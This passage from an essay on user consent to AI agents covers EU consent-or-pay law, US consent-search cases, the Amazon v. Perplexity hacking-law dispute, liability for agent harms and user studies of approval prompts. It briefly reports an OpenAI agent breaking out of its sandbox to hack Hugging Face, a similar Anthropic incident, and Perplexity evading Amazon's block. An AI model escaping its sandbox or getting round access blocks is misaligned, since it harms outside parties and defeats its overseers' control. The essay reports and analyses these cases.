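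Meta has challenged the fine in court. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta argues that the decision forces an "unviable business model" on the company. Barczentewicz also defends a paid alternative in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*. He points out that the Court of Justice accepted that a dominant company can obtain valid consent and expressly allowed a fee. In his view, the Commission probably relied on the EDPB's premise, which lawyers still dispute, that a choice between two options is inherently coercive when a company is this powerful.

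He is right about what the judgment allows. But the court allowed a fee only "if necessary" and only if it is "appropriate", and a fee could be so high that hardly anyone would consider paying it. The court didn't say how to tell when a fee is that high, so regulators have had to work it out.

European regulators had not finished their guidelines on the "consent or pay" model by late 2026. They were due to debate a draft in October 2025, according to *EU privacy watchdogs to debate draft 'consent or pay' model guidelines* (Newman, 2025). A year later, the EDPB (2026) held a meeting with the Commission, and the discussion questions for companies and campaigners still included whether a lack of realistic alternatives had played a role in data protection cases.

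In November 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave her opinion on a related case about Facebook's 2015 registration page, which said the service "is and remains free". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), she concluded that giving personal data for commercial use can be a form of payment, so a company that requires it can't call its service free. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow it, consumer groups will find it easier to argue that users give up something valuable when they consent. Meta could also use the same reasoning to present its two options as two ways to pay, which sounds much less coercive.

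When consent is invalid under the GDPR, the company cannot rely on it to use the data, and a regulator can fine the company. In June 2026 the Norwegian regulator fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner (about €1.8 million) over forced consent in its loyalty club. In *I told them forced consent was unlawful*, Hanff (2026) writes that he warned the company five years before the fine. That delay is a weakness of relying on regulators, since the company could keep using its customers' data in the meantime.

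### Letting the police in

American police normally need a warrant to search a home, but not if someone who lives there consents. If a defendant disputes the consent, the prosecution must prove that it was voluntary.

In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), four officers investigating Hattie Leath's grandson went to her house. Leath was a 66-year-old Black widow who lived at the end of a long dirt road. One officer told her he had a warrant to search the house. She said "Go ahead" and opened the door, and they found a rifle that the prosecution later used at her grandson's trial. When the defense objected to the search, the prosecution relied on her consent instead of a warrant. Leath testified that she had let the officers in of her own free will.

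The US Supreme Court held that this wasn't consent. An officer who claims to have a warrant is telling the occupant that she has no right to stop him, so her "yes" shows only that she accepted his authority. Leath's sincere belief about her own freedom didn't settle the matter, because the officer's statement had left her no choice. The court reversed her grandson's conviction.

The court was much less protective in *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). A police officer in California stopped a car carrying six men at about 2:40 a.m. because a headlight was out. After two more officers arrived, he asked a passenger whose brother owned the car whether he could search it. The passenger answered "Sure, go ahead" and helped open the trunk. The officers found stolen checks under a seat, and Bustamonte, another passenger, challenged the search.

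A federal appeals court had ruled that the state had to show that the man who consented knew he could refuse. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that whether consent is voluntary depends on all the circumstances, and that knowing about the right to refuse is only one of them. The majority thought it would be impractical to make officers give a formal warning before an ordinary search. Justice Marshall, dissenting, couldn't see how a decision made without knowledge of the alternatives was a choice at all.

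Marshall seems right about the principle. A person who thinks she must say yes isn't choosing between yes and no, even if the officer is polite. But there is some evidence that a warning wouldn't give her much more freedom.

### Guessing how free other people feel

Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns tested this in two laboratory experiments, reported in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). They asked 209 participants to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to look through in another room. Another 194 people only imagined the request and predicted whether a reasonable person would agree. Both groups rated how free they felt, or would feel, to refuse.

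In the first experiment, 100 of the 103 people who received the request handed over their phones. Most people who only imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse. Those who received it also felt less free to say no than the others expected to feel.

In the second experiment, the experimenter told people they could refuse. This didn't significantly reduce the number who agreed or make them feel freer, and those who only imagined the request still underestimated the pressure. So many people agreed that a modest effect would have been hard to detect in a study of this size, but a large one should have been visible.

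The experimenter wasn't a police officer, and participants may have trusted a researcher to treat their phones with care, so the results are a poor guide to how many people would agree to a police search. They are better evidence about judges. A judge deciding whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse has to imagine the request, much as the people who predicted refusals did.

Claude Code users also approve nearly every prompt, but mostly because the prompts are harmless or the users have stopped reading them, not because someone is standing in front of them waiting for their phone. The finding applies better when a person is waiting for the approval, such as a manager who needs a payment to go out. It also suggests that someone who reads an approval log months later and sees that each prompt had a "Deny" button may overestimate how free the user felt to refuse.

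### The three tests compared

These bodies of law differ in what they accept as an alternative and in what happens without one.

| | Releases of liability (California) | Use of personal data (EU) | Police searches (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an alternative | Doing without a nonessential service, finding another provider, or paying a reasonable fee for protection | An equivalent service without the extra data use, if necessary for an appropriate fee | Saying no, even if the person doesn't know she may |
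| Who must prove it | Unsettled in the cases above; the trial court in *Whitehead* expected the injured person to show that the release affected the public interest | The company relying on consent | The prosecution |
| What follows if consent fails | The release is void, but the injured person must still prove her claim | The company can't rely on the consent to use the data, and regulators can fine it | The prosecution generally can't use the evidence against someone whose rights the search violated |

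Suppose a company moves all its customer service to an agent but keeps a telephone line with a two-hour wait. Under the European test, the telephone line is hardly equivalent to the agent. A California court would first ask whether customers need the service. Under the approach in *Schneckloth*, a customer who agreed to the agent's request because she didn't want to wait would probably have consented, since nobody prevented her from refusing.

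Under both the California and European tests, a reasonably priced alternative is evidence that the customer had a choice. A vendor that offered to cover losses from faults in its software for a few dollars a month would therefore have a much better argument that customers on the cheaper plan had accepted the risk. The price would have to be realistic, so charging $500 a month to cover someone who pays one electricity bill wouldn't count as a real offer.

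All three tests still treat consent as either valid or not. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar whose proposal Elvy discusses, thinks privacy law should treat most consent as "murky" because people must usually consent to get access to a service. Murky consent would authorize only a limited use of data, and the company would also owe duties of loyalty and of care about risk. Elvy likes the proposal but objects that it isn't clear which uses are risky enough to need stronger consent. She would borrow from the cases on online contracts, in which judges look closely at what the customer saw.

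Solove's idea suits agents fairly well. If a user had little choice about using an agent, we could still treat her click as permission for the payment she wanted, but not for anything the vendor wanted for itself. Otherwise, a court that took her lack of choice seriously might have to invalidate the payment too, which she may not want at all.

### When an agent is the only practical route

If a bank closed its branches and its payment page, customers could pay bills only through the bank's AI agent. If the bank's terms also excused it from liability for the agent's carelessness, a customer in California would have a good argument against that clause, because banking is regulated and close to essential, and the bank controls her money. In 1979, a California court refused to enforce a similar release for banking services. In 1926, another California court refused to let a bank use the wording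 on a form to avoid liability for carelessly ignoring a customer's instruction to stop a check.

Her position would be weaker against an independent vendor whose agent she had chosen to connect to her account, because she could go back to paying the bank directly. The argument depends on whether she can do without the service, and the agent isn't essential just because it handles something essential. It would become essential if banks stopped accepting instructions any other way.

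In Europe, a bank doesn't normally need consent to use account details for a payment the customer has requested, because it needs them to perform its contract. The agent should ask separately to use the customer's payment history for advertising, and she should be able to refuse and still pay her bills. *Bumper* suggests that the prompt's wording matters too. If it reads "Your bank requires access to your contacts" when the bank doesn't, a user who clicks "Allow" has accepted a claim of authority, much as Leath did.

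An employee has fewer alternatives than a bank's customer because changing jobs is harder than changing banks. Suppose her employer requires her to use an agent, and the agent asks to read the private messages on her phone. The California cases are of little help here because nobody is asking her to waive a negligence claim. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, so the employer would usually need another legal ground. The American search cases don't bind a private employer, but a court applying their reasoning would at least have to consider the circumstances, such as whether her manager was standing beside her. The manager would probably overestimate how easy it was for her to refuse.

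The case for protection is strongest when a public office replaces its forms with an agent, because someone who needs unemployment benefits can't get them elsewhere. The GDPR's preamble cites public authorities as an example of an imbalance that makes free consent unlikely. A release of the office's liability in California would have several of the features in *Tunkl*, although public bodies often have legal immunity and may not need a release.

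If the law requires an applicant to provide her bank statements, the agent shouldn't ask for permission as though she could refuse and still have her claim considered. It should tell her that the law requires them and what will happen if she doesn't provide them. An "Allow" button would add nothing to the office's authority and would record a choice she never had. If the law doesn't require the statements, the agent should let her refuse and continue with the claim.

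### The missing payment screen

The six factors would do little to help the bookkeeper's employer. It could have bought other software or paid suppliers through its bank, and the employer itself removed the manual screen. California courts have also enforced releases in what one of them called an ordinary business transaction between businessmen. The vendor's clause would therefore probably survive this challenge for claims of ordinary negligence.

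Gross negligence might be treated differently. The 2007 ruling was about recreation, but its reasoning, that courts shouldn't protect extreme carelessness, applies to software too. The employer would need evidence of something worse than a badly worded prompt, such as evidence that the vendor's software flagged the new account number as likely fraud but its designers had chosen to hide such warnings to reduce interruptions.

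European data law has little to do with her click, because she was approving a payment, not a use of her own data. Her approval was probably voluntary under the reasoning in the search cases, because the prompt included a way to refuse and no claim that she had to go ahead. If it had read "Approved by the finance director. Run payment batch?" and the director had approved nothing, she could compare herself to Leath.

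The missing manual screen matters more if her employer blames her for the loss. The employer left her no other way to do her job, so it can't fairly complain that she used the agent. She had no particular reason to refuse this batch, though the employer might still argue that she should have. Above all, she lacked the account number, so a manual screen would have helped her mainly if it had made her look at that number before she paid.

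## What a user cannot approve on behalf of others

Consent works by waiving a right, and people can normally waive only their own. Millum and Bromwich's patient can let a doctor put a needle in his own arm, but not in another patient's. Parents, company directors and others with authority over someone else's affairs are exceptions. If a user without such authority lets an agent post photos of her dinner party, she can't accept the resulting embarrassment on her guests' behalf, only her own.

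The user's approval doesn't excuse the harm to her guests, but it is evidence that she chose the action that caused it. The guests can use the record of her approval to argue that she should answer to them, just as a vendor can use it to argue that she accepted a risk to herself.

An agent may also need something its user doesn't control, such as access to another company's website. In 2026 a federal appeals court considered for the first time how the main American anti-hacking law applies when a customer sends an agent to an online store whose owner doesn't want it there.

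### A customer says yes and the store says no

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through her account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. Amazon complained that Comet was entering customers' accounts without identifying itself.

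In an October 31 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. Amazon wrote that it had asked Perplexity in August to follow its rules and had restricted Comet when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version that got around the restriction. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

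Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which carries criminal penalties and civil liability, and on a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond its authorization, and obtained information from it. It also had to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The customers had given permission but Amazon had refused it, so the parties disputed whose decision counted.

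Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks together. With its users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and had promotional messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and blocked its IP address, so Power switched to other addresses. The court accepted that Power could at first have thought its users' permission was enough, but held that it had no authorization after the letter.

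The judges compared Power to a man whose friend has given him her key and permission to fetch jewelry from her safe deposit box. If he arrives with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, her permission doesn't entitle him to go back in. The comparison is persuasive largely because the shotgun endangers the bank's other customers. It would be less persuasive if the bank had thrown him out for ignoring its advertising.

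On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, relied on *Power Ventures* to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this approach to AI agents before. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. According to Mondaq, the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and the courts put the order on hold before it took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

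### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The appeal judges spent much of the hearing on who was entering Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, and said that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. Amazon's brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, argued that Perplexity could no more deny accessing the computers than someone who sends a mail bomb could blame the postman. Perplexity objected that this analogy reduced its users to deliverymen.

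On August 4, 2026, the court ruled for Perplexity and canceled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which depends on how information moves between the computers. The user's own browser fetches each page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

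The court therefore held that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers. The user accessed them, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not count as the one accessing them, because the CFAA applies to persons and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The California claim failed for the same reason.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray add that the *Power Ventures* court focused on authorization and assumed, with little analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's servers.

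The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access. They did not think Amazon had shown that it needed the injunction either. The court found part of Amazon's evidence, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, weak and abstract.

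How the data travels is a poor guide to who should be responsible for an agent's actions, though it is a reasonable question under a statute on breaking into computers. ChatGPT's agent mode, for instance, operates a remote browser, so OpenAI might not be able to rely on this ruling. Yet a customer who used it to buy paper towels would make the same request and give the same permission as a Comet user, and Amazon would receive the same order.

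When Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, it argued that a user may just say "order paper towels", and that Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. In Amazon's view, the user never chose to visit its store, so she can't be the one who accessed it.

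This is a good objection to the court's description of the facts, at least for vague requests, but it is weaker as an argument about permission. Someone who gives an assistant her Amazon login and asks him to buy paper towels has probably authorized him to use the account. But if Perplexity chooses the store, it is harder to say that Perplexity had no part in the visit.

### What the court didn't decide

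The court didn't decide the parties' original question, whether a customer's permission is enough when the store refuses, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that it also didn't decide whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a website. The court left open claims in tort and contract, and according to HaystackID it didn't consider a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon hadn't pursued on appeal. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

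Perplexity could therefore still lose. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

If the user is the person who accesses Amazon under the ruling, Amazon or a prosecutor could accuse her of doing so without authorization. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) stresses that a person does the accessing and that it is hard to work out which one. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users.

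Criminal charges against an ordinary shopper seem unlikely. She is using her own account, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorized access just by having an improper purpose for obtaining information she is allowed to see. The Ninth Circuit also treated the danger to users as a reason to read the statute narrowly. Her risk would be greater if she sent the agent in again after Amazon had closed her account or told her personally to stay away.

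A contract claim is more plausible. In a footnote, the court wrote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". A customer who accepted those terms and then uses an agent they forbid may be in breach. Amazon would lose almost nothing from one order of paper towels, so it would probably block the agent or suspend her account instead of suing. For someone who runs a business through her account, a suspension could be worse than a small lawsuit.

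On September 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then, Amazon had moved from hacking law to contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

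Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a popup stating that access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was using its customers' agreement to the terms to override their instruction to shop. The popup may also help Amazon later, since customers who have seen it can hardly claim they didn't know about the rule.

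### How much the user should control

The case for letting customers decide is that the account and the money are theirs, and they could take every step themselves. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically, which nobody thinks a store should be able to forbid. Techdirt adds that Amazon designed its store to make people buy more than they came for, and an agent that buys one thing and leaves avoids this. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice". *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from groups including EFF and Mozilla, supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

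Goldman worries that if websites could enforce such bans widely, people might have to research whether they may visit each service before using it. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and that companies running servers need a right to exclude people to fend off attacks, although they will claim more of that right than they need.

According to MLex (2026), Amazon told the court that agents expose website owners and the public to "rogue actions and unintended consequences", and that owners are best placed to guard against them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

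Some of the Amazon complaints about Muse that Constantin lists are much better than others, depending on whom they protect. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, and a store has good reason to want agents to do so. If an agent malfunctions and places the same order 500 times, the store needs to know what it is dealing with, or other customers may suffer. Amazon also suspects Muse of capturing and storing customers' login details. Meta says that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, and that the agent can use it without seeing it. Any remaining risk is mainly to the customer, who can accept it if someone explains it to her. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalized pages is mostly about how it sells things, and a customer shouldn't need permission to ignore recommendations.

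Stores can easily block an agent that identifies itself, for any reason. Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon block its agent. Companies would have less reason to hide their agents if stores could exclude them only for reasons like security or fraud, but a court can't easily read that limit into a statute about hacking.

### Harm to people who were never asked

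Amazon could at least write terms and display a popup, but most people whom an agent might harm don't know the agent exists. Techdirt reports that an OpenAI agent found an unknown security flaw during testing, broke out of its sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed a similar incident, in which some of its models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but because of a configuration error it wasn't.

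Nobody at either company could have consented to a break-in on the victims' behalf. Yet Techdirt reports a general view that the CFAA probably doesn't apply, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Negligence law is more promising for victims because they would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss, without having to prove intent.

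It isn't obvious who should be held responsible for an agent's action when a user has approved it. Goldman compares two earlier disputes in which courts had to decide whether a company or its customers had acted. In the *Cablevision* case, a company let customers record television programs on its remote equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab seats for popular concerts. On Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software but RMG continued to help them. He thinks courts may now have to examine how much an agent's developer does for its users, which would be expensive and could produce inconsistent results.

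Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to reply to a hostile review. The agent finds the reviewer in the booking records and drafts a reply that includes her home address. If the approval prompt shows the whole reply and the owner clicks "Allow", he is plainly at fault because he saw the address and published it. The developer may share the blame if it knew the agent tended to reveal private details and did nothing about it.

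If the prompt reads only "Post reply?", the owner's click shows that he wanted to answer the review, but not that he wanted to publish an address. The developer is then much more responsible, because it decided what the prompt would show. The owner may also be partly to blame, because he gave the agent access to his customers' records and used it to argue with one of them. A court could reasonably hold both responsible.

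That would also suit the reviewer, who can't see the prompt or the agent's logs. In California, when two people's carelessness causes a single injury, the victim can generally recover all her economic losses from either of them, and the two can divide the amount between themselves afterwards. The vendor's responsibility clause doesn't bind the reviewer because she never agreed to it. At most, it lets the vendor recover what it pays her from the owner.

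In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court gave a reason to protect bystanders more than users. It allowed people in another car to sue the manufacturer of a defective car that had hit them. The court reasoned that a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, but the people it hits have no such chance. It is unsettled whether the strict rules on defective products cover software like an AI agent, but the court's reasoning fits. The restaurant owner, unlike the reviewer, could have asked to see every reply before the agent posted it.

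A user doesn't need the consent of everyone her agent's actions affect. She can let it undercut a competitor's price or remind a tenant that rent is overdue, even though the competitor and the tenant may be worse off. A reasonable test is whether she would be entitled to do the same thing herself. If so, her approval can authorize the agent to do it for her, but clicking "Allow" can't give her a right she lacks, such as the right to publish a customer's address.

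### Blaming the software

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue, among other defenses, that their conduct didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

Under AB 316, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its agent published the address on its own initiative, but it can still argue that the restaurant owner approved the reply. Approval records may therefore become more valuable to developers. The owner can respond by showing what the prompt left out. AB 316 doesn't settle how a court should divide the loss between the developer and the owner.

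FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took a similar position in September 2026, when he resisted "anthropomorphizing" AI tools. His remarks don't bind a court, but companies have reason to pay attention because the FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

The Ninth Circuit also called the Assistant a tool, which moved responsibility for access from the developer to the user. Someone who shares Ferguson's view could just as easily hold the developer responsible for supplying a bad tool. Calling an agent a tool means that some person or company must be responsible for it, but deciding which one requires other reasons.

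### What developers tell their agents

Developers also try to stop agents from taking some actions even when users approve them. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, treats consent as one of several factors to weigh when an action might cause harm. If a user wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally respect her choice. But Anthropic asks Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive outsiders on a client's behalf. A few prohibitions, such as the one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whatever the user says.

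Under the constitution, Claude should also check consequential approvals against whatever else it knows, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this only as a report that someone approved. Anthropic adds that stopping to ask is usually most worthwhile right before a destructive action.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Users can change many default behaviors, but they can't override the rules OpenAI places at the top, including those against serious harm to others. The Model Spec also tells agents to stay within the scope they agreed with the user, limit side effects and prefer reversible steps.

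When an action is irreversible, both companies rely partly on asking the user again. This makes sense when the user would be the one harmed, such as when an agent is about to delete her only copy of a file, but it protects other people less. A second prompt gives the restaurant owner another chance to notice the address, but the reviewer still hasn't agreed to anything. In such cases, the agent sometimes has to refuse or leave the address out.

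One objection is that this makes the developer a judge of what its customers may do. A user may know things the agent doesn't, such as that the reviewer asked the restaurant to publish her new business address. An agent that constantly second-guessed users would be irritating, and a company could use concern for others as an excuse to protect its business partners. This would worry me more if the rules stopped users from doing ordinary things that somebody dislikes.

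These rules mostly concern serious or irreversible harm. In such cases, a mistaken approval can hurt someone else much more than a mistaken refusal hurts the user, who usually loses some time.

How well the rules work also depends on how well the agent understands its situation. Anthropic's models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, so a general instruction to avoid harming outsiders gave them little reason to stop. A bystander normally can't sue to enforce the constitution or the Model Spec, although she might cite them as evidence of what the developer knew it should prevent.

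### The supplier who is still waiting

The bookkeeper had her employer's authority to spend its money, so most of the $18,400 dispute is between the employer, the bank and the vendor. But the real supplier never agreed to the new account number, and the bookkeeper's approval couldn't waive the supplier's right to payment. Her employer will usually still owe the invoice, unless the supplier's carelessness helped the thief, for example by letting him take over its email account.

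If the employer sues the vendor in California, AB 316 prevents the vendor from arguing that the agent sent the money by itself, but the vendor can still cite the bookkeeper's approval.

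## Approval systems that give the user more to decide on

The vendor can still cite the bookkeeper's approval, but it proves little, mainly because the prompt gave her almost no information. Vendors could show users more in each prompt, let them settle questions in advance, or hand most of the decisions to a second model. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how well each works.

### Prompts that show consequences

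Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the approval prompt doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

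Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to explain why an accurate prompt about the next action can still mislead. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The third and fourth kinds of prompt contained the same facts, but the third listed the agent's steps in time order, while the fourth picked out the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

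| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

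Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organizing it is less certain. There were 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 when the information was organized, compared with 39 when it wasn't. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version, perhaps because a single sentence can't convey a long chain.

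Volunteers also approved fewer legitimate requests, 103 out of 120 with the most organized prompt compared with 110 with the plainest. That could be chance, but even a small drop matters when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, and the study's rates carried over, then in every 10,000 requests, users with the most organized prompt would stop about three more dangerous ones than users with the plainest, but would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones. Users would probably be less suspicious than the volunteers, who faced a bad request half the time, so they would refuse fewer harmless requests but also miss more dangerous ones.

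Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the study's median times, answering 200 prompts would take about 1 hour 50 minutes with the best design and 54 minutes with the plain one. It makes sense to save the better prompts for the few actions a day that could do serious damage.

### The bookkeeper's prompt, rewritten

Hossain and colleagues based their design on four principles. The prompt should repeat the user's original instruction word for word. It should show the exact action that will run, taken from the software's own records instead of the agent's description. It should state the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps that matter. Finally, the user should be able to check every claim, and the prompt should admit what the software doesn't know. The bookkeeper's prompt might then read:

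> You asked: "Clear the supplier invoices due this week." The next action is to run a payment batch that includes $18,400 to a supplier's account ending in 4471. This account number replaced the supplier's usual one at 9:12 this morning, following an email. There is no record that anyone confirmed the change with the supplier. You can open the email, the change, or earlier payments to this supplier.

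This prompt doesn't label the payment as fraudulent, because the software can't determine whether it is. The first line is little help here, since her instruction didn't restrict which accounts the agent could pay. If her employer had a written rule to pay only accounts already on file, the prompt could have included it, and the conflict would have been obvious.

The new wording would also help the vendor. If the bookkeeper read it and still clicked "Allow once", she would be much more like the buyer who approves a chandelier without inspecting it. If she clicked without reading it, after 41 routine prompts, her click would still be weak evidence of what she knew, but the vendor could no longer be blamed for hiding the change.

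A summary like this can also be wrong, and a mistake stated confidently may be worse than no summary. In a separate test without human participants, the software that traced where the agent's files had come from detected 107 of 120 violations. Any violation it misses never appears on the user's screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice when a summary is deliberately wrong, but they recommend doing so.

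### Rules written in advance

A standing rule seems to avoid the problem of tired users, because the user writes it before the prompts begin. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

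One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let eight actions run and asked the participant about the other ten. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, though that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than everyone else, but the gap was at least as large among participants from the original random assignment.

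The main reason is that the rules settled very little. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the user later in the day. The agent carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. A person had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible, given the options. The spending category covered both the ride to the airport, which the user needed, and the lounge pass, which she hadn't requested, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. But coarse categories don't fully explain the choice. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers still chose "ask". They wrote their rules before seeing what the agent would do that day.

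It is harder to explain why people who had written rules then approved so much of the overreach they were asked about. They approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with automated review. People with stricter rules never saw some of these prompts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but that can't explain why more overreach got through in total. Perhaps they felt the rules were already protecting them, though Yan's data can't confirm this or rule it out. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design provides.

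Some of these approvals were valid consent. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, but a user who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and says yes has authorized the purchase. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems to do little harm. It is more troubling that people approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the task, they had said the agent should never take. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, and no real money or messages were at stake.

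Narrower rules would probably help more. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could offer a rule for that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which partly addresses the worry that repeated approvals reflect fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a similar system that reuses an earlier decision only within limits the user has chosen. The system handled 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without asking again, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. Thirteen of them had previously used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

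### A second model as the default reviewer

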